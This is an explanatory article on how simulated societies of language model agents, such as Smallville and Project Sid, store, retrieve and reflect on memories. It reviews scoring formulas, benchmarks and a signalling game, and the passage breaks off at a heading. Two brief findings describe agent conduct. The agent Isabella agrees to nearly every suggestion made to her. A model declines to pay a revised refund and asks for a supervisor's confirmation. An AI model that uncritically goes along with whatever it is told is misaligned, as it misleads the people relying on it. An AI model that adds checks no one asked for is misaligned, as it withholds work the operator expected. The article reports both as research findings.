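# Memory and shared artifacts in simulated societies of language model agents

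## Simulated towns, and how a language model agent acquires a past

A simulated society of language model agents is a computer experiment in which researchers put characters into a shared virtual world and a language model chooses what each of them does and says. A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues whatever text it receives. The best-known of these worlds is Smallville, a cartoon town of 25 inhabitants that Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) presented in *Generative Agents*. *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024), from the company Altera, describes much larger groups of agents living in the video game Minecraft. In both worlds agents got to know each other and passed on news, and in Minecraft they also paid taxes and voted to change the tax rate.

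None of this could happen unless something carried over from one moment to the next. A language model on its own carries nothing over.

### What a model keeps between calls

Each time a program uses a language model, it makes a call, sending in some text and getting more text back. Given an input *x*, the model produces a probability distribution p_θ(y | x) over possible continuations *y*, where θ stands for the numerical weights, which are set during training and not changed by calls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes such a system as stateless, meaning that every call begins from scratch.

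Chatbots seem to contradict this, since they can refer back to something the user typed ten minutes earlier. They can do so because the software around the model sends the whole conversation again each time. The developer documentation in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* is explicit about it: by default, the developer's program has to supply the full history with every request. The earlier replies in that history need not even come from the model, because the developer may write them. (A feature still in testing lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation instead. They delete it within an hour of its last use.)

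The context window is all the text that a model can refer to in one call, including the reply it is producing. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the text the model was trained on. Developers measure it in tokens, which are fragments of about four characters. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that windows have grown from about 4,000 tokens in early GPT models to more than 200,000. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announced a window of a million tokens, which can hold a novel of half a million words (roughly 670,000 tokens).

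*Memory in the Loop* (2026) gives three reasons to doubt that a big enough window would make separate storage unnecessary, none of which depends on the window's size. The model has to process every token in the window again at every step, which costs money. Models also tend to miss facts in the middle of a long text. And an agent that runs for long enough will overflow any window, at which point its performance drops suddenly rather than gradually. A simpler reason is that a window of any size is empty at the start of each call, so the text has to be stored somewhere between calls until a program loads it again.

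### The agent loop

A language model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. On each pass, the program collects an observation, looks up relevant stored text, and puts both into the context window. It then prompts the model for an action, carries it out, and stores a record of the result. Agents that do paid work run in much the same way. In the software-writing agents that *Memorix* (2026) describes, the surrounding program intercepts the model's request for a tool, runs the tool, and appends the result to the context window.

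Suppose an agent called Ana meets a new neighbour on Monday. When their conversation ends, the program adds a line to a file: "Monday, 9:10. Met the woman at number 4. Her name is Ruth. She is painting her gate." On Tuesday the simulator reports that the woman from number 4 is outside. The program searches the file, finds Monday's line, and pastes it above the question of what Ana does next. The model writes, "Good morning, Ruth. How is the gate coming along?"

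Overnight, the name was stored in the file, not in the model, so the researchers could have loaded a fresh copy of the model on Tuesday morning and Ana would still have greeted Ruth by name. If someone deletes the line, Ana has to ask Ruth who she is, and if someone changes "Ruth" to "Rosa", Ana will probably call her Rosa.

A real case of this kind occurred in Smallville. Sam Moore, who at the start does not know Latoya Williams, runs into her in the park, where she tells him about a photography project. Later he greets her by name and asks how the project is going. The greeting alone would be weak evidence of memory, because the observations that Smallville's program gives its agents already include people's names. The question about the project is better evidence. The researchers got still better evidence by cutting off access to the stored records. Abigail Chen then denied knowing Rajiv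 Patel, an acquaintance she could describe warmly when the records were available.

An agent can also start with memories of events that were never simulated. Park and colleagues wrote one paragraph about each character before the run, and the program split it at the semicolons into separate memories. John Lin, a pharmacist, therefore began his first morning with memories of a wife, a son and a couple next door whom he had known for several years. These memories are seeds, facts that the experimenters supplied beforehand, and they went into the same store as everything John later observed. So when an agent "knows" something, it matters whether it learned it during the run or had it from the start.

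Words such as "know", "remember" and "decide" are shorthand here. Park and colleagues also use such language, and in a footnote they compare their agents to animated Disney characters and disclaim any "genuine agency".

### Smallville and Project Sid

Park and colleagues wanted to create characters that an onlooker would find believable. They drew on game design and human-computer interaction, where developers had mostly scripted such characters by hand, and proposed using theirs in games, rehearsals of difficult conversations and trial runs of new social platforms. The 25 agents lived in a town with a café, a college, shops and a park, and ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time. The main run covered two days of game time, but it took several days of real time and cost thousands of dollars in model fees, which partly explains why it was so short. The researchers call the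 timescale limited and say the agents' robustness is largely unknown.

Ahn and colleagues instead propose "civilizational progress" as the ultimate benchmark for agents. They define a civilization as a society with specialized roles, organized governance and advances in areas such as science, art and commerce. Their agents live in Minecraft, a game in which players dig, craft and build in an open landscape. The agents run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, since older models did not get nearly as far in collecting the game's items. Their design, called PIANO, divides each agent into ten modules that run at the same time, including memory, speech and goal-setting. Each module is a stateless function that reads from and writes to a shared "Agent State". This is the same loop as Ana's, except that several modules write to the file at once.

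Project Sid is known for its thousand agents, but its results on culture come from a single run with 500, because the runs with more than 1,000 overloaded the Minecraft server and sometimes left agents unresponsive. Most of its other findings come from groups about the size of Smallville's or somewhat larger.

| World | Agents in the run | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville | 25 | Two game days | Spread of news, acquaintance, a party |
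| Project Sid | 49 | 4 hours | Collecting items |
| Project Sid | 50 | Over 4 hours (12 game days) | Relationships |
| Project Sid | 30 | 20 minutes | Specialized roles |
| Project Sid | 29 | 20 minutes | Taxes and votes |
| Project Sid | 500 | 2.5 hours | Memes and a religion |

Neither group set out to forecast what an agent with an email address would do. Project Sid comes closer because it aims to build agents that can live alongside people, but it counted items collected, taxes deposited and keywords spoken, all inside Minecraft.

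### Three things that persistence can mean

When researchers report that something in such a world persisted, they may mean any of three things. A record persists if a line written in Ana's file on Monday is still there on Tuesday. Ana's behaviour persists if she is still friendly, or still a baker, from one day to the next. An effect on others persists if Ruth, or the town, stays different because of something Ana did. These are easy to confuse because all three occur together in the cases that make good stories.

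A record can remain in an agent's memory without affecting what the agent says. Rajiv Patel, an agent in Smallville, had heard about Sam's campaign for mayor, and the conversation was in his memory stream (the time-stamped list of an agent's records). When asked about the election, he replied that he had not been following it closely. How a program chooses which records to retrieve is therefore a separate question from whether it keeps them.

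Agents do not always need a record of their past to behave consistently. Mei Lin tended to greet her husband formally, ask politely about his day, and end by telling him that it had been good talking to him. Park and colleagues suspect that this manner came from instruction tuning, the stage of training that makes a model polite and helpful. If so, she would talk like that even with no stored memories. The roles in Project Sid seem to depend on more than the model's training. Thirty agents with identical personalities and a common goal settled into being farmers, guards or engineers, and each mostly kept to its role for the length of the run. When the researchers removed the module that lets agents form profiles of one another, the roles stopped lasting. Both conditions used the same model, so its weights cannot explain the difference. The run lasted twenty minutes, though, and a language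 model assigned the role labels afterwards from the agents' stated goals.

The standard example of an agent affecting others is the Valentine's Day party in Smallville. The researchers gave one agent, Isabella Rodriguez, the intention to hold it, and five of the twelve agents who had heard about it came to her café. The guests relied on records in their own memory streams, so they could still have come if someone had wiped Isabella's after the invitations went out. An agent's effects on others may therefore last longer than its memory of causing them.

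### Closed worlds and real accounts

Both worlds are closed simulations, in which the experimenter holds the entire state of the world and nothing the agents do affects anything outside it. Smallville's server keeps a data file with each agent's location, current action and the object it is using. A user can make Isabella's stove burn by typing that it is burning. The experimenters can also read every agent's memory stream, and they used this to check that agents who claimed to know about the party had really heard of it.

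A real-world account is an identity with login credentials on a service that someone else runs, such as an email provider or a code-sharing site. It lets an agent's actions reach outsiders. If Ana emails Ruth, the message ends up in Ruth's mailbox, where Ana's operators cannot edit it. The central question for the subject is which of the three kinds of persistence researchers should expect in agents with such accounts, once they have seen it in a closed world.

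The simulations may be relevant to it, because working agents have the same basic limitation and get around it in the same way. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes Anthropic's engineers as writing that each new session of a long-running agent "begins with no memory of what came before". In their solution, one agent first sets up a working environment, and a second then writes code in it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of such systems, likewise treats memory as persistent state that programs write, update and retrieve outside the model. Ana's file would be an ordinary component of such a system.

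### Simulating people and sampling agents

Much of the debate over these simulations concerns whether they are good models of human beings. Social scientists would like to use them to study polarization or to try out policies, with each agent standing in for a person. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that the evidence does not yet support this use. They point out that an agent can produce a convincing transcript of a voter's reasoning while arriving at the vote by a process unlike any voter's.

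That objection mostly doesn't apply to the question about accounts, because here the simulated agents are not standing in for anyone. They are language models in loops, as are the agents with accounts. Isabella, for example, received many suggestions for her party, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event, and rarely said no, although they did not suit her character. This would be a defect in a model of a café owner, but it is a useful finding about language model agents and worth checking in agents that answer real requests. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) also treats the models themselves as the subject, putting the question of what social tendencies different models have before any attempt to replicate human patterns.

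Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, go further and want agent societies to be studied in their own right. They say a valid society needs agents with objectives of their own, shared rules, autonomy, and enough scale and sustained interaction to produce collective patterns, and they think no existing system has all four. Smallville falls short on scale and, they argue, because its agents shared cooperative goals. The second objection seems slightly harsh, since Sam wants to be mayor and Tom Moreno says he dislikes him, though Isabella's habit of agreeing with everybody supports this objection. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has the scale, but its public posts don't show how much the agents decided and how much their human users prompted.

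Part of Li and Tao's criticism applies just as much to someone who wants to learn about agents. They warn that the order in which agents act, what each can see, what each knows at the start and how the prompt words its role can all drive the results. Isabella is a sample of gpt-3.5-turbo playing a hospitable café owner, with two days of accumulated records, in a town where almost everyone is nice. The same model with a different role and a mailbox would be a different sample, and so would a 2026 model.

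## How the memory stream records, retrieves, reflects and plans

Ana's file held a single line about Ruth, so her program could easily find it. An agent in Smallville records far more. At each time step, the server sends it every agent and object within its visual range, and the program saves them all, even an empty refrigerator or an unoccupied library desk. The list soon became too long for the context windows of 2023, and Park and colleagues think the full list would distract the model even if it fit.

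Having the model summarize everything an agent has experienced gave bland results. When the researchers asked the agent Isabella what she was passionate about these days, she answered from a summary of her whole life and talked about collaborations for events and cleanliness in a café. When the program picked out a few relevant records instead, she talked about making people feel welcome and mentioned her Valentine's Day party. The memory stream therefore keeps everything, and the program selects a small part of it each time the agent has to act.

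### Records and the retrieval score

Each record in the memory stream contains a sentence in plain English and the times when the program created and last retrieved it. The most basic records are observations, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries". The program chooses among records using a query, a short text about the current situation. When John Lin notices his son Eddy taking a walk, for example, the program runs one query about John's relationship with Eddy and another about what Eddy is doing. It then rates every record for recency, importance and relevance.

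Recency is 0.995^*h*, where *h* is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the record.

When the program creates a record, the language model rates its importance as a whole number from 1 to 10. The prompt gives brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as a 10. The model rated cleaning up a room a 2 and asking a crush out on a date an 8.

Relevance measures how close the record is in meaning to the query. The program converts both texts into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that it can treat as directions in space, and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

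relevance = (*m* · *q*) / (|*m*| |*q*|)

Here *m* is the embedding of the record and *q* is the embedding of the query. Embeddings of texts on the same subject tend to point in similar directions, so their cosine is close to 1.

The three ratings have different ranges, so the program rescales each of them with the formula (*x* − min) / (max − min). On each measure, the highest record now has a 1 and the lowest a 0. The final score is a weighted sum:

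score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. The program puts the top-ranked records into the context window, as many as fit.

Suppose someone asks an agent, "What is happening on Valentine's Day?", and the agent has only three records. The figures in the next three columns are invented, and the rest follow from the formula.

| Record | Hours since retrieval | Importance | Similarity | Scaled recency | Scaled importance | Scaled relevance | Score |
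|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party invitation | 24 | 6 | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 2.10 |
| Breakfast | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| A crush | 40 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.60 |

The invitation comes first, as it should, and breakfast comes last even though the agent ate it an hour ago.

Rescaling undoes much of the slow forgetting that the decay factor of 0.995 would otherwise produce. Before rescaling, recency takes about 138 game hours, or nearly six days, to fall by half, and it is still 0.79 after 48 hours, the length of the main Smallville run. The program then stretches the recency values to fill the range from 0 to 1. In the example, the unscaled values are about 0.89, 1.00 and 0.82, so a gap of less than 0.2 becomes a gap of 1. If an agent's only two records were one hour and two hours old, their rescaled values would be 1 and 0.

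The clock also restarts whenever the program retrieves a record. LangChain's *How to use a time-weighted vector store retriever*, the documentation for a widely used software library, describes a retriever with the same kind of clock, in which frequently accessed memories stay "fresh". In the example, if the program retrieves only the invitation and someone repeats the question an hour later, the invitation's score rises from 2.10 to 2.71, although the agent has learned nothing new. An agent can therefore keep returning to a subject partly because it came up recently.

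Later programs have kept some parts of the formula and dropped others. LangChain's retriever adds similarity to recency, with no importance rating and no rescaling. *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*, part of the simulation toolkit Mesa-LLM, keeps the 0.995 decay factor and the rescaling but does not yet include relevance, so an agent gets the same records whatever the question is. *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of city travel, adds matching by keyword and by place and time. The next table scores the same three records under four formulas. It assumes a decay rate of 0.005 per hour for LangChain, treats hours as simulation steps for Mesa-LLM, and divides importance by ten in the unscaled version.

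| Formula | Invitation | Breakfast | Crush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 2.10 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Same three terms, unscaled | 2.34 | 1.70 | 2.37 |
| LangChain | 1.74 | 1.60 | 1.57 |
| Mesa-LLM | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without rescaling, the crush scores slightly higher than the invitation. Under LangChain's formula, breakfast scores higher than the crush. A real agent can fit many records into its context window, so these differences matter most for records near the cut-off. They still support a warning in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) that even a small adjustment to the weights can greatly change an agent's actions, plans and reflections. The textbook has students run the same scenario with a standard memory and with one biased towards negative events.

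The formula leaves out some things that matter to a person. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), a critique of social simulations with language models, argues that similarity in meaning does not capture causal relevance or lasting commitments. If Ana promises on Monday to feed Ruth's cat on Thursday, her memory file records the promise as one more sentence. Whether she retrieves it on Thursday depends on the wording of that day's queries and on the importance score the model gave it on Monday.

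### Reflection

Park and colleagues asked Klaus Mueller, a sociology student in Smallville, which acquaintance he would choose to spend an hour with. With only observations to draw on, he chose Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour, because Wolfgang appeared most often in his records. But the two had only ever met in passing. A better answer required the generalization that Klaus and Maria Lopez both cared about research, which no single observation contained. Once the program let him form such generalizations, he chose Maria.

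Park and colleagues call these generalizations reflections. The program adds up the importance ratings of the agent's latest observations and starts reflection when the sum passes 150. In practice, the agents reflected two or three times a day.

Each round of reflection has two steps. The program first gives the model the 100 most recent records and prompts it for the three most salient high-level questions they could answer, such as what topic Klaus is passionate about. It then uses each question as a query to retrieve records, numbers them, and prompts the model for five insights, with the numbers of the supporting records. One such insight was that Klaus "is dedicated to his research on gentrification (because of 1, 2, 8, 15)". In *The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents*, Feng, Feng and Qin (2023) interpret both steps as summarizing, since the model compresses 100 records into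 three questions and then writes a summary with citations.

The program stores each insight in the memory stream, with pointers to the records the model cited, and ranks it alongside observations for later retrieval. Later reflections can cite earlier ones, so they form trees with observations at the bottom and increasingly abstract statements above them. A researcher can follow the pointers from an insight down to the observations behind it. However, Park and colleagues do not describe a step in which the program checks that the cited records support the insight.

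Reflection also helped Maria when she was asked what she might give Wolfgang for his birthday. Without her reflections, she did not know what he liked, despite many conversations with him. When she could draw on them, she suggested books or software for mathematical music composition.

These cases are hand-picked. In the interview answers that Park and colleagues print, Klaus says he would like to spend time with Ayesha Khan because they share an interest in research, but she was also the agent he had dealt with most often. Reflection gave him a reason for his choice but may not have changed it.

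The program also generates a short description of each agent's character and updates it at regular intervals. It retrieves records about the agent's core characteristics, current occupation and feelings about recent progress, has the model summarize them, and adds the agent's name, age and traits. The program includes this description in many of its prompts, so a record can influence a decision through the description even if the program never retrieved the record for that decision. This may be part of the reason Isabella came to describe herself as very interested in literature after others made many suggestions for her party. Park and colleagues attribute her compliance to instruction tuning, but the records of what she had agreed to were also available whenever the program rewrote her description.

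### Plans and surprises

A language model that chooses one action at a time can make choices that are each sensible but make no sense together. When Park and colleagues gave the model the background of an agent named Klaus and the time, and asked what he should do, he ate lunch at noon, again at 12:30, and again at 1:00. They use this example to argue that agents need plans, but the prompt they describe also contained no record of the earlier lunches. Such a record might have prevented the repeated lunches without a plan.

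Agents in Smallville plan each day in outline first and then in detail. The program gives the model the agent's description and a summary of the previous day, and the model outlines the new day in five to eight pieces. The paper does not specify how the program produces this summary, as Feng and colleagues note, and they assume that it queries for the previous day's plan. Eddy Lin's outline includes classes from 10:00 and work on a composition from 1:00 to 5:00. The model then divides the outline into hour-long pieces, so that Eddy begins the afternoon by brainstorming ideas, and divides those into steps of 5 to 15 minutes, such as getting a snack at 4:00 and taking a short walk at 4:05. To reduce the number of model calls, the program works out these small steps only for the near future.

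Each plan includes a place, a starting time and a duration. The program stores plans in the memory stream with the observations and reflections, so it can retrieve an agent's plans when another agent asks what that agent will do tomorrow.

At every time step, the program also shows the model what the agent just observed and asks whether the agent should continue with its plan or react. An agent who is painting and observes an easel will usually continue. When John came home early and saw Eddy walking in the garden, the program retrieved and summarized what John knew, which was that Eddy was working on a composition and liked to walk while thinking about music. The model proposed that John ask him about it. The program then rewrote John's plan from that moment on and started a conversation. The model wrote each agent's lines using a summary of what that agent remembered about the other.

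### What the believability test measured

Park and colleagues interviewed the agents to test whether the parts of this architecture make a difference. They let the town run for two game days with every part switched on, then asked the agents questions in five categories: self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections. The questions included "Who is running for mayor?" and "Your breakfast is burning! What would you do?"

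The program produced answers under four conditions, which differed only in the types of record it could retrieve. For a human comparison, the researchers recruited one crowdworker per agent to watch a replay of the agent's life, look through its memory stream and answer in character. One hundred evaluators then each watched a replay of one agent's life. For one question from each category, they ranked the five answers from most to least believable.

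The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, which Xbox Live uses to rank players. Like the Elo system in chess, it gives higher ratings to competitors who beat others more often.

| Condition | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

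All the differences between pairs of conditions were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the agents without any memory.

Park and colleagues also report an effect size of *d* = 8.16, "or eight standard deviations", between the full architecture and the version without memory. By convention, a Cohen's *d* of 0.8 already counts as a large effect. The reported 8.16 is easy to misread because Cohen's *d* normally divides the difference between two averages by how much individual scores vary, whereas the standard deviation that TrueSkill reports, about 0.7 here, measures the system's uncertainty about the rating. That uncertainty shrinks as more rankings come in, so *d* would have been larger with a thousand evaluators of the same opinions. The figure also does not follow from the ratings and deviations in the paper, for which the usual pooled formula gives about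 12.2.

Park and colleagues do not report TrueSkill's settings. If they used the usual defaults, the ratings imply that evaluators would prefer the full architecture's answer to the no-memory answer about 93 percent of the time. Reflection clearly helps, but on the same assumption evaluators would prefer the full architecture's answer to the one without reflections only about 69 percent of the time. Roughly half of the total gain, 4.43 of 8.68 rating points, came with access to plain observations. How the rest divides between plans and reflections is less certain, because no condition had reflections without plans.

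The crowdworkers' answers are a modest standard. Park and colleagues used them to represent basic competence, not the best that people could do, and replaced four of the first 25 sets because they were not written in coherent sentences or in the agent's voice.

A more serious limitation is that every condition used the same two days of history, which the full architecture had produced. An agent without access to its reflections was answering questions about events that those reflections had helped to shape. Park and colleagues chose this design because separate runs would have diverged and become hard to compare, and they expect it to understate the differences between conditions. It cannot show how an agent would have behaved without reflection during those two days. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* states that removing reflection made agents' behaviour degenerate within 48 simulated hours,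 but Park and colleagues never ran such a simulation.

The test also measured believability rather than accuracy. The evaluators could consult the memory stream, which should have helped them spot answers that contradicted it, but an invented detail could still seem believable if it suited the character. Some questions, like the one about the burning breakfast, require hardly any memory.

### Memory designs since 2023

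*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memories still score records by combining recency, importance and relevance. The agents in *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) also use model-rated importance and weighted retrieval. What happens to a record after the program creates it has changed more than the scoring formula.

*Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) divides any memory system into four stages: extracting information, managing it, storing it and retrieving it. Smallville's program does little to manage information. It adds reflections and plans to the list but never corrects or removes an old record, so an outdated fact remains beside its replacement. Most newer designs do more to manage memory, and often leave that work to the agent.

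The simplest such design is a text file, like the CLAUDE.md-style memory files that coding agents use. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* counts these files among the many applications of one principle, that the agent manages its own memory. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) calls several more elaborate systems "agentic memory" because the agent controls the memory operations. One of them, A-MEM, links notes to one another, as in a card index. *Akashic* (2026) describes another, MemGPT, as moving information between the context window and outside storage, much as an operating system moves data between RAM and disk.

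Other systems store summaries but differ in whether they keep the original text, as a comparison in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) shows. MemoryBank replaces the events in a block of time with a summary, so if the summary leaves out Ruth's name, no later search can recover it. Self-Controlled Memory keeps the raw text alongside a summary of each item. *Akashic* adds that frequent summarizing requires extra model calls, while infrequent summarizing risks overflowing the context window.

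A third approach separates kinds of memory that the Smallville program keeps in one list. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) distinguishes records of episodes, general facts, knowledge about other people, and tasks with their deadlines. It also reports that when nothing limits what an agent retains, costs rise while the coherence of its story and its recall of social facts get worse. Such a system would store Ana's promise about the cat as a task.

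*The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* (2026) describes a system by Lu and colleagues in which each memory has a chain of evidence leading back to particular messages. Changes to memory must be proposed and verified before they take effect, and the system keeps a history of revisions. Smallville's reflections also point to their evidence, but they have no such verification or revision history.

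### Comparing designs on the same task

To determine which of these designs works best, researchers have to hold the task and the model fixed and change only the memory, rather than rely on interviews with Klaus. Mishra and Mishra (2026) did this in *When Does Memory Help?* for agents that use tools in customer support, computer operations and personal assistance. In a typical task, a customer and an agent agree on a partial refund in one session, but the agent is not yet allowed to pay it. The customer revises the amount in a later session. In a third session, the agent has to pay the latest amount, which it can learn only from memory.

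The agents had either no memory, a replay of all earlier transcripts, retrieval by embedding, a running summary written by a language model, or a store of facts in which new values overwrite old ones. A hybrid combined the fact store with retrieval. On tasks with an updated fact, Mishra and Mishra's full test with three models gave these success rates:

| Memory | Success on updated facts |
|---|---|
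| None | 0.00 to 0.05 |
| Full replay | 1.00 |
| Embedding retrieval | 0.30 to 0.95 |
| Running summary | 0.80 to 1.00 |
| Fact store | 0.70 to 1.00 |

Retrieval did badly because it returned both the old and the new amount without showing which was current. In the pilot study, the hybrid did worse than the fact store alone because its retrieval half brought back outdated values. The summaries did well because the model rewrote them after every session and kept the latest value. A summary can keep a refund amount up to date and still lose what is particular about a character, as in Isabella's bland answer about her passions.

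The memory stream also keeps old facts alongside new ones, so it might have the same problem. Mishra and Mishra did not test the Smallville formula, which, unlike their retriever, includes recency. But the formula measures recency from the last time a memory was retrieved. If Ruth told Ana yesterday that she had moved, and Ana retrieved the old address an hour ago when somebody asked for it, the old address may now score as more recent than the new one.

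Mishra and Mishra also found that agents often fail to use what they retrieve. In 55 of the pilot's updated-fact tasks, the retrieved text contained the correct latest value, but the agent acted on it in only 30. In Smallville, by contrast, the agent Rajiv Patel apparently failed to retrieve what he had heard about the election. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026), which tests agents that look up information about building projects, finds more trouble at the retrieval stage. Its agents usually received text from the right project and topic, but key facts were missing.

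An agent may also have a reason not to act on a memory. When Mishra and Mishra ran one set of tasks with Claude Opus 4.8 and a full replay, the model's success rate was only 0.75. In the transcripts, the model could quote the revised refund, but it declined to pay and asked for a supervisor's confirmation because the only evidence was its own earlier messages repeating the customer's claim. A scorer that checked only whether the refund went through would count this as poor memory, although a shop might prefer this caution.

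The results come from a preprint by two independent researchers, who used scripted customers and only one version of each type of memory. The version matters, because using a language model instead of hand-written rules to extract facts reduced the fact store's success from 1.00 to 0.40 on one set of tasks. The good result for full replay also depends on short histories, since each agent had only four to six sessions. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* reports that on another benchmark, MemoryArena, replacing an active memory with a long context window reduced task completion from over 80 percent to roughly 45 percent. Even on Mishra and Mishra's short histories, replay cost 2.7 times as much per session as no memory on the simplest support tasks.

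Organizing memory also seems to help with other kinds of task. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on problems such as counting and tracking a changing state. Agents that only retrieved from the chat history consistently failed, and did little better when they could retrieve twenty items. Agents that organized their own memory outperformed them with every model tested, by varying margins. But current agents have not mastered accurate retrieval, learning during use, long-range understanding or selective forgetting, according to a summary of the benchmark MemoryAgentBench in *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future*.

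### Two agents, five memories and an invented code

These comparisons all involve an agent working alone. In a society, agents also have to remember conventions that work only if others remember them too. Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Signals to Structure*, using a signalling game in which two agents have to invent a code.

In each round, both agents see four objects, drawn from a set of eight that differ in colour, shape and size. One agent, the sender, knows which of the four is the target and sends a short string of symbols. The receiver guesses the target from the string, and then both learn the answer. The symbols have no meaning at the start. Random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. Both agents ran on gpt-5.4-mini and played for 200 rounds.

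Talebirad and colleagues showed all agents the last 20 rounds and varied what else they could use. In the first version, they had nothing else. In the second, each agent had a private notebook of up to 150 words, which it rewrote every round. In the third, each had a private codebook with ten slots and could change one entry per round. The fourth added a note for general rules to the codebook. In the fifth, both agents could read a public table, compiled by the game, of the signals that had worked. With 27 possible messages, the average accuracy over the last 50 rounds was as follows.

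| Memory beyond the last 20 rounds | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Public table | 0.827 |
| None | 0.660 |
| Private notebook | 0.653 |
| Private codebook | 0.527 |
| Codebook with general note | 0.460 |

The notebook did no better than having no extra memory, and the codebooks, whose slots filled up with old and conflicting entries, did worse. The general note was the closest thing in the game to a reflection in Smallville, but by round 30 it was only restating the instructions, so asking a model to write general notes does not guarantee that they will be useful.

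The notebook also helped in two other versions of the game. With 25 possible messages, made of two symbols instead of three, agents with a notebook reached 0.867 and those without it 0.747. With 64 messages, the figures were 0.760 and 0.580. With only eight messages, one for each object, both groups averaged 0.542, because early confusions were hard to repair without spare messages. Talebirad and colleagues conclude that memory architecture matters more than the number of messages. That seems too strong given the tie in the main comparison. Most of these averages come from three runs each, and Talebirad and colleagues call the results indicative rather than conclusive.

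They also tested whether agents without a notebook just needed to see more history. With 64 messages, extending their view from 20 rounds to 40 left accuracy at 0.52, while agents with a notebook reached 0.94 with a view of only ten rounds. Each setting was run only once, but the results suggest that a written convention can improve accuracy where a longer transcript does not.

Notebooks did not always keep the convention stable. Accuracy sometimes fell late in the game. The notebooks suggest this happened because some senders, while rewriting their notes, assigned an established signal to a different object, and the receiver kept interpreting it the old way.

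## Relationships, joint plans and the spread of ideas

The two players in the signalling game did well only while their separate notebooks listed the same meaning for each signal. Acquaintance between agents also depends on separate notes. Ana's file has lines about Ruth, and Ruth's file has lines about Ana, but no third file records their friendship. A relationship between two agents therefore consists of matching records in two memories that change how each acts towards the other.

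Two agents' memories of each other can match without having the same wording if they describe the same relationship. When John Lin asks his son Eddy about his composition, the model writes his question from his memories of Eddy. The same model then writes Eddy's reply from Eddy's memories, which describe John as a caring father who takes an interest in Eddy's schoolwork.

### Missing and conflicting records

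If someone deletes every line about Ana from Ruth's file, Ana still greets Ruth by name, but Ruth asks who she is. By the definition they no longer have a relationship, but Ana's memories can help to rebuild it. If Ana explains that they met on Monday, Ruth's program stores a new line recording that a neighbour called Ana claims to have met her. Ruth now has a record of what Ana told her, not of the meeting. Park and colleagues ran a similar test when they cut off Abigail's access to her records but left Rajiv's memories untouched. Abigail denied knowing him.

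If both agents lose their records of a relationship, the simulator's data may still contain evidence of it. John and Mei Lin would wake up in the same house with no memory of their marriage, and their programs would immediately start recording observations of each other. The model might well infer from the shared bedroom that they are married.

Two agents may also remember the same matter differently. John told a user that he, Yuriko and Tom had all agreed to vote for Sam Moore because they liked his platform. Tom told Isabella that he didn't like Sam and thought him out of touch, though he had praised Sam's hard work in a conversation with John. These exchanges may come from different runs, but they suggest how a mismatch could arise. Tom says something friendly about Sam, and John records an agreement that is not in Tom's memory. Nobody would notice the mismatch until election day, and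 the two would still have a relationship, because both agents' other records describe them as colleagues and friends who like to discuss local politics.

### Two days in Smallville

Park and colleagues measured relationships with a simpler test. At the start and end of the two-day run, they asked every agent about every other agent, in the form "Do you know of Maria Lopez?", and counted a pair if each knew of the other. From these pairs they calculated the density of the network, which is the share of possible pairs that actually exist:

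density = 2*E* / (*V*(*V* − 1))

Here *V* is the number of agents and *E* is the number of pairs who know each other. With 25 agents there are 300 possible pairs. Density rose from 0.167 to 0.74, so the average agent went from about 4 acquaintances to almost 18. At the end of the simulation, the researchers also asked each agent whether it knew about Sam's candidacy for mayor and about Isabella's Valentine's Day party.

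| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Agents who knew of Sam's candidacy | 1 | 8 |
| Agents who knew of Isabella's party | 1 | 13 |
| Pairs who knew of each other (approximate) | 50 | 222 |

Two agents can count as having a relationship without ever having spoken, because each only needs to know of the other. John's initial memory includes knowing of his neighbours Tamara Taylor and Carmen Ortiz but not having met them, so he could truthfully answer yes about both. If Tamara had also heard of John, the two would count as having a relationship. The answers also do not show whether this knowledge changes what either agent does.

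For every agent that claimed to know about the party or the candidacy, the researchers found the conversation in which it had heard the news. They checked claims of acquaintance in the same way and found that 6 of 453 answers (1.3 percent) had no support. It is not clear what the 453 answers include, since 25 agents answering about 24 others gives 600 answers per round. If they are only the yes answers at the end, then 447 were genuine, and the 222 pairs account for about 444 of them. Nearly all acquaintance would then have been mutual, as expected when a conversation leaves a record in both memories.

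The "no" answers were not checked in this way, and Rajiv's answer about the election shows that interviews can miss news an agent has stored in memory. In *Infected Smallville*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) reran the town with a newer model and found that the original interview method, which summarized a few retrieved records before the model answered, often left out critical information. They replaced the summary with the full text of up to 1,000 relevant records. The counts of 8 and 13 may therefore be somewhat low.

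### Isabella's party

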